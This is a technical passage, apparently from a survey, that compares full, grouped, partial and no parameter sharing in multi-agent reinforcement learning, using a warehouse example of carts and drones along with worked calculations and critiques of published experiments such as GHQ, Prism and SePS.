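Suppose the carts' critic has to learn the average return of a cart that turns left at a certain junction, and $n$ carts each make that turn once in an episode. Each return has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two returns have correlation $r$. The variance of their sum is $n\sigma^2$ plus $r\sigma^2$ for each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

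$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}$$

For 12 carts and $r = 0.2$, this is $3.2/12 = 0.267$ times the variance of one sample, so the mean of the 12 samples is as precise as the mean of 3.75 independent ones.

| Correlation | 12 carts are worth | 3 drones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

More carts add little once the correlation is substantial. At $r = 0.2$, doubling the fleet to 24 raises the figure only to 4.3, and no number of carts can raise it above $1/r = 5$.

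Anything that affects many carts at once, such as a rush of orders, a blocked aisle or a reward shared by all machines, raises the correlation. Carts that work close together also tend to meet the same events. Competition for the same shelves can lower the correlation, or even make it negative, because one cart's gain is another's loss.

In a simulator, the simplest remedy is to run several independent copies of the warehouse. Carts in different copies share no events, so ten copies give as much information as 37.5 independent samples. The calculation also underestimates how precisely actions can be compared. If six carts turn left and six drive forward during the same rush of orders, the rush raises both averages and largely cancels out of the difference between them.

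### When another type's data hurts

Full sharing would add 2,400 cart samples to the drones' 600. Whether that helps depends on which way each type's data pushes the shared parameters.

Let $g_C$ be the gradient from the carts' samples and $g_D$ the gradient from the drones'. If the network takes a small step of size $\eta$ along some direction $g$, the carts' expected return changes by about $\eta\, g_C \cdot g$ and the drones' by about $\eta\, g_D \cdot g$. The dot is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. *HyperMARL* (2024) measures conflict between agents by the cosine of the angle $\phi$ between their gradients:

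$$\cos\phi = \frac{g_C \cdot g_D}{\|g_C\|\,\|g_D\|}$$

A step along one type's gradient raises the other type's return when the angle between their gradients is below 90° and lowers it when the angle is above 90°. The second case is called interference.

For example, take a network with two parameters, and let $g_C = (3, 1)$ and $g_D = (-2, 1)$. The inner product is −5 and the angle is 135°. Since carts supply 80% of the samples, the shared gradient is

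$$0.8\,(3, 1) + 0.2\,(-2, 1) = (2, 1)$$

With a step size of 0.01, this update raises the carts' return by 0.07 and lowers the drones' by 0.03. With separate networks, each type follows its own gradient, and the carts' return rises by 0.10 and the drones' by 0.05. The drones do worse under sharing because they are outnumbered. Adding a label for each type doesn't remove the problem, since the two types still share most of the network's parameters.

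Sharing can also work better than training separately. If the drones' gradient were $(2, 1)$, only 8° from the carts', the shared step would raise the drones' return by 0.066, compared with 0.05 from a step of their own. Sharing would also give the drones a less noisy gradient estimate.

When two types' gradients are at exactly 90°, neither affects the other's return, but sharing can still slow learning. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) calls this gradient dilution. If $M$ gradients of equal length are all at right angles, the cosine between each one and their average is $1/\sqrt{M}$, or 0.71 for two types and 0.45 for five. With five types, a shared step of fixed length gives each type 45% of the improvement it would get from a step of the same length in its own direction. The paper's experiments use a single agent whose task has several phases.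 Fewer than 2% of the phases had a gradient that opposed the shared update, and the cosine fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{M}$, so the harm from sharing there was mostly dilution.

*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) found a similar pattern inside a language model. Gradients from reasoning tokens were nearly at right angles to gradients from tool-use tokens, while gradients from tokens of the same kind pointed in similar directions. The paper describes this as interference and recommends separate parameters. By the calculation above, however, gradients at right angles slow progress on both skills but don't damage either.

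Separate networks prevent interference and dilution between types. Updating the carts' network can still change the drones' returns by changing how the carts behave, but it can't overwrite what the drones' network has learned.

### Theory for large populations

A ride-hailing company may have thousands of cars but only a few types of car. Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)*, show that a much simpler system closely approximates one like this. They divide $N$ cooperating agents into $K$ classes, with $N_k$ interchangeable agents in class $k$, and give each class one decision rule. They then compare this population with one in which every class is infinitely large. In that limit, called the mean field, chance differences between agents average out, and one representative per class is enough to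 describe the system.

The result needs several assumptions:

- Agents in a class have the same rewards and dynamics, and all agents choose from the same finite sets of states and actions.
- Agents influence each other only through the proportions of agents in each state and taking each action.
- Rewards are bounded, and small changes in those proportions cause only small changes in rewards, transitions and policies.
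- The discount factor $\gamma$ is small enough for errors not to build up over time.

For any such policy, the average return per agent in the real population then differs from its mean-field value by at most a constant times

$$e_1 = \left(\sqrt{|\mathcal X|} + \sqrt{|\mathcal U|}\right)\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sqrt{N_k}$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal U|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With equal classes, the part that depends on class sizes becomes $\sqrt{K/N}$. It shrinks as the population grows and rises with the number of classes.

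This bound applies when agents respond to proportions of the whole population, such as "1% of all machines are drones that are charging". If they respond to proportions within each class, such as "half the drones are charging", the sum becomes $\sum_k 1/\sqrt{N_k}$. The table gives both versions for 1,000 agents, without the constants.

| Class sizes | Proportions of the whole population | Proportions within each class |
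|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 500 and 500 | 0.045 | 0.089 |
| 990 and 10 | 0.035 | 0.348 |
| Ten classes of 100 | 0.100 | 1.000 |

A class of ten agents hardly changes the first column, but its members may still do poorly, because the bound covers the average over all 1,000 agents. If each of the ten lost 3 points of return, the average would fall by only 0.03. In the second column, the same ten agents account for about 90% of the error. If there are only ten drones and every cart's best action depends on what fraction of them are charging, chance variation among the drones affects every agent.

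The condition on the discount factor is severe. It requires $\gamma S_P < 1$, where

$$S_P = 1 + L_Q + L_P(2 + L_Q)$$

and $L_P$ and $L_Q$ measure how strongly transitions and policies respond to the proportions. If both are only 0.1, $S_P$ is 1.31 and $\gamma$ must be below about 0.76. Rewards ten steps ahead then count for less than a tenth of their value, whereas many experiments use a discount factor of 0.99.

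The theorem also supports only part of the case for group sharing. Mondal and colleagues compare policies that already give each class one rule, so they don't show that identical agents lose nothing by sharing. The theorem does show that one rule per class can be enough for planning. But their learning algorithm updates all the classes together, using a joint estimate of advantage, so it isn't evidence that the classes can learn good rules when trained separately.

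### How similar a group must be

Agents in real groups are rarely identical. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (Cont and Hu, 2025) extends the theory to competing agents that differ within their groups. It bounds the average exploitability, which is the average amount an agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The bound has one error term that grows as groups get smaller and another that grows with the differences between agents in the same group.

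In their example, a fraction $\alpha$ of $N$ firms pay one price for raw material and the rest pay another. Treating them as two groups instead of one multiplies the group-size error by $\sqrt{\alpha} + \sqrt{1-\alpha}$. That is 1.41 for an even split and 1.34 for a split of 80% to 20%, the same as between carts and drones. In return, the error from differences within groups falls to zero. Two groups are sure to have the smaller total bound once the number of firms exceeds

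$$N^* = \frac{c}{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference in price and $c$ is a constant that depends on the game. Halving the price difference quadruples the threshold. Moving from an even split to one of 99% to 1% raises it about 25 times. A rare type that differs only slightly from a common one may therefore be better off in the common group, at least until the population is very large. $N^*$ compares upper bounds on the error, however, so the best point to split could come earlier.

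Cont and Hu find that the bound depends on the average difference in reward across agents but on the worst-case difference in dynamics. One cart with a faulty wheel could therefore spoil the guarantee for its whole group, while a cart with a slightly unusual reward would affect it much less.

When the population is large and the number of groups is fixed, the best grouping under this bound is close to the one found by K-means. This standard clustering method groups agents so that each agent is as close as possible to its group's average. K-means needs a numerical description of every agent, which the designer must know or estimate in advance.

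The same theory gives a reason for caution about using one policy that receives each agent's characteristics as input, because those characteristics add dimensions to the state. In continuous spaces with $D \ge 3$ dimensions, the group-size error falls only as $N^{-1/D}$. For 1,000 agents, going from three dimensions to eight raises that factor from 0.10 to 0.42. Grouping avoids the extra dimensions but introduces some error by treating similar agents as identical. The bound covers arbitrary smooth games, and a neural network may do much better on a particular one.

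### Groups that still learn together

Sharing a network only within groups doesn't require training the groups independently. *GHQ* (Grouped Hybrid Q-Learning; Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) keeps a separate network for each group but links the groups during training. Its main tests are StarCraft battles in which Marines attack enemies and Medivacs heal allies.

GHQ builds on QMIX, in which each agent's network estimates the value of its possible actions and a mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into one team value. The team value never falls when an individual value rises, so each agent can choose its own highest-valued action. GHQ gives the Marines one agent network and one mixing network, and gives the Medivacs a separate pair. Each group learns from its own prediction error.

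Three links remain between the groups. Both learn from the same team reward, and both mixing networks receive the full state of the battle during training. An additional training objective is meant to increase the mutual information between the groups' histories, so that one group's history helps to predict the other's. To compute this objective, each group needs information from inside the other group's network. With fully separate training, each group would learn only from its own observations and rewards, without this objective or access to the full state.

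Yu and colleagues compared GHQ with a fine-tuned QMIX. These are some of the average win rates over five runs:

| Allied Marines and Medivacs | Enemy Marines | GHQ | Fine-tuned QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 15 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 8 and 3 | 21 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 8 and 4 | 23 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 12 and 4 | 30 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

GHQ did better in most of these battles, but the evidence is weaker than the reported significance tests suggest. Yu and colleagues ran those tests on 500 artificial results per method, which they generated from the averages and standard deviations of the five real runs. In an ordinary test on five runs each, the gap of 0.14 is just significant at the usual threshold and the gap of 0.10 is not. GHQ also took about 1.5 times as long to compute as QMIX. Since GHQ changes the grouping, the mixing networks and the training objective together, we can't tell from these win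 rates how much the grouping contributed.

### Practical advantages

With one network per type, the designer doesn't need padding. In StarCraft, a Marine has six basic actions and one attack for each enemy, so it needs 27 outputs against 21 enemies. A Medivac has one healing action for each ally instead of the attacks, so a shared network would have to pad the Medivac's action list to the length of the Marine's. In the warehouse, avoiding padding takes about twice as many parameters, which matters little in a simulator.

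Each type can also have its own learning rate, memory and training schedule. If the company switches to a different model of drone, it can retrain the drones' network without changing the carts' network.

A thirteenth cart can start work with a copy of the carts' network, without further training. Full sharing has the same advantage if its labels identify only types, but a network with individual labels has no trained label for the new cart. Copying is safe only while the fleet stays close to its size during training, since fifty carts in a warehouse cause traffic jams that never occur with twelve. Chang and colleagues ran their trained policy with 64 to 1,024 pedestrians among 16 vehicles and 8 cyclists. As the crowd grew, pedestrians walked in larger groups and in more similar directions. The policy clearly responds to crowding, but these measurements don't show whether the pedestrians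 still moved safely or efficiently.

One network per type can also fail badly. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, trained two drones to chase targets and two observers to spot targets for them. The drones shared one network and the observers shared another, because the two types have different inputs and outputs. This team averaged a reward of −4 in evaluation, while a team with four separate networks averaged 125. Rewards varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 142 for the separate networks, but the shared version's reward never rose above zero during training.

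LeRoy and Kolb suggest that the shared version had trouble handling different types of agents, but that explanation doesn't fit well with a design that gave each type its own network. One possible cause is poor tuning. Another is that, as Mavroudis and colleagues warn, agents of the same type that share a policy behave identically unless their observations distinguish them. LeRoy and Kolb describe no identity label, so two drones that saw the same targets would tend to chase the same one. Sharing a policy between two agents can at most double the training data, which does little to offset the harm if they get in each other's way.

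## The case for separate networks even among identical agents

LeRoy and Kolb's two drones illustrate a problem that grouping by type doesn't solve, which is that identical agents often do best when they take different roles, such as chasing different targets. Supporters of separate networks therefore treat sharing as a constraint, because it forces all the agents to have the same policy when the best combination may include different ones.

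### A game that a shared policy can't win

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how much sharing one policy can reduce a team's reward. In their example, an even number $n$ of agents each pick 0 or 1 once, simultaneously and without observing anything. The team gets a reward of 1 if the first half all pick one value and the second half all pick the other, and 0 otherwise. With four agents, 0011 and 1100 win and the other fourteen combinations lose.

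Suppose all the agents use one policy, which picks 1 with probability $p$. Each winning combination needs $n/2$ agents to pick 1 and $n/2$ to pick 0, so the expected reward is

$$J(p) = 2\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^{n/2} \;\le\; 2\left(\tfrac14\right)^{n/2} = \frac{2}{2^n}$$

The bound holds because $p(1-p)$ is never more than 1/4, its value at $p = 1/2$. Four agents with a shared policy earn at most 1/8, and twelve earn at most 1/2,048. With separate policies, the first half can always pick 0 and the second half can always pick 1, which earns a reward of 1.

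Kuba and colleagues compare only full sharing with no sharing, but the same calculation works for groups. If agents 1 and 2 share one network and agents 3 and 4 share another, the team can earn 1. Now pair agent 1 with agent 3 and agent 2 with agent 4, and let the pairs pick 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$. To win, each pair must contain one agent that picks 0 and one that picks 1, so

$$J(p, q) = 2\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q) \le \tfrac18$$

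The second network has gained the team nothing. Other ways of dividing the four agents fall in between:

| Agents on each network | Networks | Best expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1 | 0.125 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 2 | 0.125 |
| {1, 2, 3} and {4} | 2 | 0.148 |
| {1, 3}, {2} and {4} | 3 | 0.25 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 2 | 1 |
| One agent each | 4 | 1 |

Grouping does no harm as long as no group contains agents from both halves. A designer who doesn't know which agents belong to which half is unlikely to find such a grouping by luck. Randomly splitting twelve agents into two groups of six has a 1 in 462 chance of separating the halves.

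Separate networks avoid the need to guess, but the agents still have to learn which number to pick. If each of twelve agents starts by picking 0 or 1 with equal probability, the team wins one attempt in 2,048 on average, and it gets no reward to learn from until its first win. With 32 agents, the first win takes about two billion attempts on average. The example therefore concerns which policies a shared network can represent, and gives no reason to expect separate networks to find the best ones quickly.

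A defender of grouping by type could also object that the agents aren't really identical, because swapping the choices of agents 1 and 3 turns 0011 into 1001, which loses. The first two agents have a different role from the last two, and the winning split is the one between these pairs.

A small change to the rules meets this objection. Let the team earn 1 whenever exactly half of the agents pick each value. Any two agents can now trade choices without changing the reward, and the best shared policy earns

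$$\binom{n}{n/2}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

This is 0.375 for four agents and 0.23 for twelve, so a shared policy still earns less than separate policies, which earn 1. The gap is much smaller than in the original game, though, and any split into two equal groups can earn 1. With two agents, both versions of the game are the same as the narrow aisle, where one cart has to go and the other has to wait.

### When sharing loses nothing

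Sharing is harmless in some games where agents need to act differently. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, define a class of cooperative games for which they state that the best shared policy is as good as the best set of separate ones. A game belongs to the class if it meets three conditions:

1. All agents have the same set of actions. The state is a list of local states $s = (s^1, \dots, s^N)$, one per agent, and every local state comes from the same set.
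2. Reordering the agents, along with their local states and actions, doesn't change the transition probabilities and only reorders the rewards. For every reordering $M$, $P(Ms' \mid Ms, Ma) = P(s' \mid s, a)$ and $R(Ms, Ma) = M R(s, a)$.
3. Each agent $i$ has a one-to-one function $o^i$ from full states to a common set of observations. Reordering the agents reorders their observations in the same way: $(o^1(Ms), \dots, o^N(Ms)) = M(o^1(s), \dots, o^N(s))$.

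The main example is a task in which $N$ agents have to cover $N$ landmarks, such as three carts that have to reach three chargers. Each cart observes its own position and velocity, the relative positions and velocities of the other carts, and the relative positions of the chargers. From this it can work out the whole layout and its own place in it. One policy can then follow the rule "find the assignment with the least total driving and go to your own charger". Under this rule, three carts in three places go to three different chargers, and two carts that trade places also trade chargers.

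Read literally, condition 3 is too strict for three or more agents. If carts 2 and 3 trade places, the state changes, but the condition requires cart 1's observation to stay the same. A one-to-one function can't map two different states to the same observation. The condition makes sense if the observation doesn't identify which of the other carts is which.

The theorem doesn't cover Kuba's game, but which condition the game breaks depends on how the agents' local states are defined. Chen and colleagues say it breaks condition 3, because every agent observes the same raw state, so reordering the agents can't reorder their observations. This is right if the local states differ, for example if they are the agents' numbers, 1 to 4. But the game has only one state, and one could equally say that all four agents have the same local state. Condition 3 then holds trivially and condition 2 fails,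 because 0011 earns 1 while 0101, the same choices with agents 2 and 3 swapped, earns 0.

The narrow aisle is a bigger problem for the theorem. The two carts have the same actions and the same local state, swapping their actions leaves the reward unchanged, and both observe the task's only state. All three conditions hold, yet the best shared policy earns 0.5 and the best separate policies earn 1. The theorem is therefore too strong as stated and needs a further condition, such as that no two agents are ever in the same local state. In the charger task, carts can't occupy the same spot, so sharing loses nothing there.

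Chen and colleagues also use the idea to train without a central computer. Each agent updates its own copy of the policy from its own experience, then replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. This keeps the copies close together without pooling experience. Chen and colleagues prove that this process converges when the critics are linear and every agent observes the full state. In a toy example, averaging the policies made convergence slightly faster.

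### What a label changes

Agent indication removes the constraint in Kuba's game because a single policy can then pick 0 for agents 1 and 2 and 1 for agents 3 and 4. Each agent needs its own label, since a type label would be the same for two carts in the aisle and couldn't distinguish them.

*HyperMARL* includes an experiment on two such games, with teams of 2 to 32 agents and a plain policy gradient. In the game where agents had to choose different actions, a shared policy without labels did worse as the team grew, while a shared policy with labels stayed close to the best possible reward. In the game where they had to choose the same action, both shared versions earned the maximum at every size, whereas separate networks did well in small teams and got worse in large ones. The labelled shared network was the only design that did well in both games. However, the networks had a single layer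 and received no observations, so learning to use the label was about as easy as possible.

Labels are less reliable when each role requires a long sequence of actions. Christianos and colleagues built a task in which each agent must move to the landmark of its own colour but cannot see its own colour. They kept the number of agents fixed and increased the number of colours. The labelled agents had all the information they needed, but updates for some agents interfered with what others were learning. *Low-Rank Agent-Specific Adaptation (LoRASA) for Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2025) makes a similar criticism of labels and adds that agents of the same unit type in StarCraft needed different behaviours.

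### Identical robots in different roles

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, object to sharing one policy among robots of the same type because it prevents physically identical robots with the same goal from taking different roles. They distinguish physical differences, such as those in sensors and motors, from behavioural ones, where two robots respond differently to the same input. Two identical drones monitoring a site, for example, could differ only in behaviour, with one surveying from a distance and directing the other to places that need a closer look.

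That objection is too broad if the robots have different observations or individual labels. Bettini and colleagues call the resulting differences in behaviour "apparent" heterogeneity, because all the robots still run one policy, and argue that it is brittle outside the simulator. For example, a shared policy might send the cart nearer to the aisle in first. If the carts are 2.00 and 2.05 metres away and their sensors are off by up to 10 centimetres, each may measure itself as nearer. With separate networks, cart 1 can always go first. But a fixed label would give the same protection, because it doesn't depend on a sensor. So noise is a better argument against using observations to separate the roles than against using labels.

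The HetGPPO method gives every robot its own policy network and critic. Robots within range exchange messages, and a graph neural network combines the information from neighbours. Training adjusts the messages as well as the actions. No robot needs to know the full state, so the robots can train without a central computer.

Bettini and colleagues compared this design with a version in which all robots share parameters, in simulation and on real robots. HetGPPO succeeded on tasks that required the robots to behave very differently, where the shared version failed. On tasks that both could learn, HetGPPO was more robust to noise during training and deployment. However, separate networks tie each role to a particular machine. A replacement for cart 1 can take over its network, but a thirteenth cart has no network of its own and no obvious one to copy.

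### Nine hundred players in a dilemma

So far the case has concerned teams that want the same thing. Weng and Lee, in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study identical agents whose interests conflict. They place 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid whose edges wrap around. At every step, each agent chooses to cooperate or defect against its four neighbours, and its reward is its average payoff from the four games. The payoffs depend on a harshness $D$. These are an agent's payoffs for $D = 0.25$:

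| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −0.25 |
| Agent defects | 1.25 | 0 |

Defecting always pays $D$ more in the current round, but two cooperators both do better than two defectors. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The agents learn with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the long-run value of each action. Agents usually choose the action with the higher value, and a temperature sets how often they deviate. When the two values differ by 0.25, an agent picks the better action 92% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 56% at a temperature of 1. Weng and Lee vary the training temperature, which they call exploration strength. They then stop training and measure the share of cooperative actions at a temperature of 0.1.

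With one network for all 900 agents, cooperation fell steadily as either exploration or harshness increased. Weng and Lee then divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90 and gave each group its own network. For each level of exploration, they recorded the greatest harshness at which cooperation stayed above a cut-off. As exploration increased, this limit fell steadily for the single network, while for the groups it fell at first, then levelled off and partly recovered when exploration was strong. Weng and Lee conclude that grouping lessens the collapse in cooperation.

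The cut-offs make this conclusion much weaker than it sounds. Weng and Lee counted cooperation as collapsed below 55% for the single network but below 15% for the groups, because the groups cooperated much less to begin with. A single network with 50% cooperation, the rate expected from agents flipping coins, has therefore collapsed, while groups with 20% have not. The text gives no other cooperation rates, and those for individual settings appear only in plots. Grouping made cooperation less sensitive to exploration, but the result doesn't show that it made agents cooperate more.

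Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to a shared network that can't represent what all the agents need. I doubt capacity is the problem. An agent observes only its own last action and those of its four neighbours, each with two possible values. That makes 32 possible observations, so 64 numbers are enough to store any set of action values, and the network has 770 parameters. Larger networks also collapsed under strong exploration.

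A more likely cause is that the same observation means different things at different times. Four cooperating neighbours may be a stable cluster late in training or a coincidence early on, and the network has to average over both. Weng and Lee tested this by adding the current temperature and the stage of training to the single network's input. Adding only the temperature helped a little at low and medium exploration but made things worse at high exploration. With both inputs, cooperation stayed stable and even rose slightly as exploration increased. This was the best remedy in the paper, and it uses one network for all agents.

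The result may not hold for other learning algorithms. The single network still collapsed when the optimiser, loss function, discount factor and population size were changed, but all of these tests used DQN. DQN trains on a store of past samples, which held 90,000 here. With 900 agents feeding one network, the store covers the last 100 steps. If each group of 90 has its own store of the same size, it covers 1,000 steps, so grouping would also change how old the training data are. Policy gradient methods don't have this problem because they discard their samples after each update.

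The game also limits how far the result transfers. Weng and Lee's agents gain by defecting, at least in the short run, so a low rate of cooperation may partly mean that they have learned to pursue their own reward. In a warehouse where all machines earn a common reward, no cart gains by defecting.

### Separate networks that reuse experience

When agents have separate networks, each network has fewer samples to learn from. Shared Experience Actor-Critic (SEAC), introduced by Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht in 2020, compensates by training each agent on the other agents' samples as well as its own, weighting the others' samples to correct for differences between the agents' policies.

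Borrowed samples become less useful as the agents specialise. Suppose cart 1 goes into the aisle with probability 0.9 and cart 2 with probability 0.2. When cart 1 learns from cart 2, a sample of going has a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and a sample of waiting has a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. A small share of the borrowed samples therefore carries most of the weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 100 borrowed samples are equivalent to about 25 of cart 1's own.

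The weights also can't correct for the fact that each cart has a different partner. Let cart 1 go with probability 0.6 and cart 2 with probability 0.4:

- In cart 1's own samples, going earns 0.6 on average and waiting earns 0.4, because cart 2 usually waits. These samples push cart 1 towards going.
- In cart 2's samples, going earns 0.4 and waiting earns 0.6, because cart 1 usually goes. These samples push cart 1 towards waiting by the same amount.

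If both sets of samples count equally, the pushes cancel on average. The same happens to cart 2, so the team stays at an expected reward of 0.52, and separate networks have the same problem as a shared one. The carts can still settle into different roles if each gives borrowed samples less weight than its own. The problem is also milder when agents in different roles observe different things, because a borrowed sample then mostly affects what the learner does in the other agent's situation.

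### Sharing only some of the parameters

In the aisle example, a shared network learns nothing even from a successful trial. Suppose each cart goes with probability 1/2, and in one trial cart 1 goes while cart 2 waits, so both earn a reward of 1. Cart 1's sample raises the probability of going and cart 2's sample lowers it by the same amount, so the network doesn't change.

*GradPS* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for this kind of cancellation in individual neurons. It calls a neuron futile if the agents' gradients for it conflict so much that they cancel out. During training, it makes several copies of each futile neuron and assigns agents whose gradients agree to the same copy. Agents on the same copy still pool their updates, but the copies can diverge. All agents continue to share the other neurons.

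This amounts to group sharing one neuron at a time. Instead of a single map $\mu$ from agents to networks, there is a map $\mu_j$ for each neuron $j$:

$$\mu_j : \{1, \dots, N\} \to \{1, \dots, C_j\}$$

where $C_j$ is the number of copies of that neuron. Full sharing sets every $C_j$ to 1, and ordinary group sharing uses the same map for every neuron. In the warehouse network, a neuron in the second layer has 128 incoming weights and a bias. Copying the incoming parameters of 20 such neurons once would add 2,580 parameters, compared with 18,000 for a whole second network. The groups can also differ between neurons, so two carts could share everything about avoiding obstacles and little about choosing an aisle. Qin and colleagues report that the method learns diverse policies and performs well.

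Copying neurons may separate more than necessary. *HPS*, a method from 2026, divides each update to a neuron's weights into a change of direction and a change of scale. For example, going from weights of (3, 4) to (6, 8) doubles the scale and leaves the direction unchanged. In the HPS experiments, different agents' updates mostly made similar changes to direction but different changes to scale. The method therefore keeps the shared weight vectors at length 1, so that only their direction can change, and gives each agent its own multipliers. It outperformed earlier methods on four sets of tasks, including two versions of StarCraft.

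### Prism

Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, also let agents rescale shared directions, but they do so for a whole layer at once. They write the layer's weight matrix as

$$W = U\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,V^\top$$

This is the form of a singular value decomposition. Each column of $V$ picks out a pattern in the layer's input, the matching column of $U$ gives the output it produces, and the entry of $s$ sets the strength. All agents share $U$ and $V$. They also share some of the strengths, and each agent $i$ multiplies the rest by a mask of its own:

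$$m_i = \max\!\big(0,\; s_{\text{norm}} - \sigma(t_i)\big)$$

Here $s_{\text{norm}}$ is the list of these remaining strengths, each divided by the largest, $t_i$ is a list of thresholds that agent $i$ learns, and $\sigma$ maps each threshold to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose two strengths, 2 and 1, can be masked, so $s_{\text{norm}} = (1, 0.5)$. Cart 1 has squeezed thresholds of 0.2 and 0.7. Its mask is (0.8, 0) and its strengths become 1.6 and 0, so it ignores the second pattern. Cart 2 has squeezed thresholds of 0.9 and 0.1. Its mask is (0.1, 0.4) and its strengths become 0.2 and 0.4. The two carts respond differently to the same input, although they share both patterns.

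Training adds two terms to the usual objective. One rewards agents for switching off different patterns, and the other keeps the columns of $U$ and $V$ nearly perpendicular, so that changing the strength of one pattern doesn't affect another.

Prism's main attraction is that it needs little memory per agent. For a layer with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs and $A$ agents, it stores at most $2d^2 + d + Ad$ numbers. With 128 units and twelve carts, that is 34,432, compared with 196,608 for twelve separate layers and 32,768 for two. Prism could therefore give every cart its own behaviour with about the same memory as two groups, though it would save nothing with only two agents.

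Kim and colleagues measured how much of the total storage goes to agent-specific extras, and compared Prism with two other partial-sharing methods. SNP removes different neurons for each agent, while Kaleidoscope gives each agent a mask over every weight.

| Agents | Prism | SNP | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 66.2% |
| 16 | 1.7% | 8.9% | 94.0% |
| 128 | 8.3% | 24.9% | 99.2% |
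| 1,024 | 14.8% | 32.0% | 99.9% |

The performance comparison used five runs per method. Full sharing beat separate networks in a food-gathering game and in StarCraft, where agents do well by acting alike. In a set of robot tasks, where each agent controls part of one simulated body, separate networks did better than full sharing. Prism matched or exceeded the other methods in most of these tasks, and it remained competitive while using half as many parameters as separate networks.

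The robot tasks are hard for a shared policy because all the agents receive the same observation. Without labels, every leg of a four-legged robot has to make the same movement. Kim and colleagues also tested a shared network with labels on that robot. The results improved when they wrote the network's weights in the new form, and improved further when they added masks and the reward for diversity. Labels alone therefore did not give the best results, even though the four legs are built much alike.

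Prism needs tuning for each task. Kim and colleagues used different settings for the three sets of tasks. When they removed the diversity reward, performance on the four-legged robot dropped substantially. They tested Prism only with methods that learn from stored samples, as DQN does, and left policy gradient methods such as MAPPO to future work.

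## What simulated teams show about data saved and performance lost

Several research groups have trained the same simulated team under two or more of these schemes and compared the results. In 2021, Christianos and colleagues published a comparison across twelve tasks, along with their clustering method, Selective Parameter Sharing (SePS).

### How Selective Parameter Sharing finds the groups

SePS chooses the groups before reinforcement learning starts:

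1. All agents act at random for a while. The program stores every observation, action, reward and next observation, along with the number of the agent concerned.
2. An encoder network receives only an agent's number and outputs a normal distribution over lists of five numbers. The program draws a code $z$ from this distribution. A decoder network receives $z$, the agent's observation and its action, and predicts the reward and the next observation.
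3. Once both networks are trained, the program runs K-means on the agents' average codes. Each cluster becomes a group with its own policy network.

The encoder and decoder learn together by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid i)}\big[\log p(r, o' \mid o, a, z)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid i)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z \mid i)$ is the code distribution for agent $i$, $o'$ is the next observation, and $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution common to all agents. The expectation measures how well the decoder predicts. The $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term penalises code distributions that differ from $p(z)$, with a weight $\beta$ of 0.0001.

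The decoder already has the observation and the action, so $z$ helps only with other differences between agents. Suppose two robots deliver the same red shelf and only one earns a reward. The decoder can predict both rewards only if the robots have different values of $z$. If the robots had the same rewards and dynamics, different values would not improve the predictions.

K-means needs the number of clusters in advance. Christianos and colleagues tried choosing it with the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within clusters to the distance between them, and got the groups an expert would pick. In a warehouse test with nine robots and three colours, using too few clusters lowered returns, but using too many did little harm.

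Clustering on early data from random behaviour may not separate agents that start with the same task but have different tasks later in the episode. SePS would also group the two carts at the narrow aisle together, since their rewards and dynamics don't distinguish the one that should go from the one that should wait.

### Twelve tasks in four environments

The tasks come from four environments:

- In the coloured-landmark tasks described earlier, each agent must find the landmark of its own unseen colour. The reward is dense, meaning that it gives feedback at nearly every step.
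- In the warehouse tasks, each robot must deliver shelves of its own colour and observes only the 3 × 3 squares around it. Robots of different colours also have different actions. The only reward is 1 for a correct delivery.
- In the foraging task, agents and food items have levels. Agents can collect an item if their levels add up to at least the item's level, but they can't observe each other's levels.
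- The StarCraft map MMM2 has seven Marines, two Marauders and one Medivac, which all receive the same reward.

Christianos and colleagues compared SePS with separate networks and with full sharing, both with and without agent indication. All versions used A2C, an actor-critic method, with a critic that receives only the agent's own observation. Once SePS has chosen the groups, they therefore train independently. These are some of the results, with standard deviations across runs:

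| Task | No sharing | Group sharing (SePS) | Full sharing, no labels | Full sharing, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 30 agents, 3 equal colours | −385 ± 35 | −370 ± 39 | −1,301 ± 165 | −444 ± 21 |
| Landmarks, 30 agents, 5 unequal colours | −388 ± 41 | −379 ± 78 | −1,339 ± 44 | −722 ± 104 |
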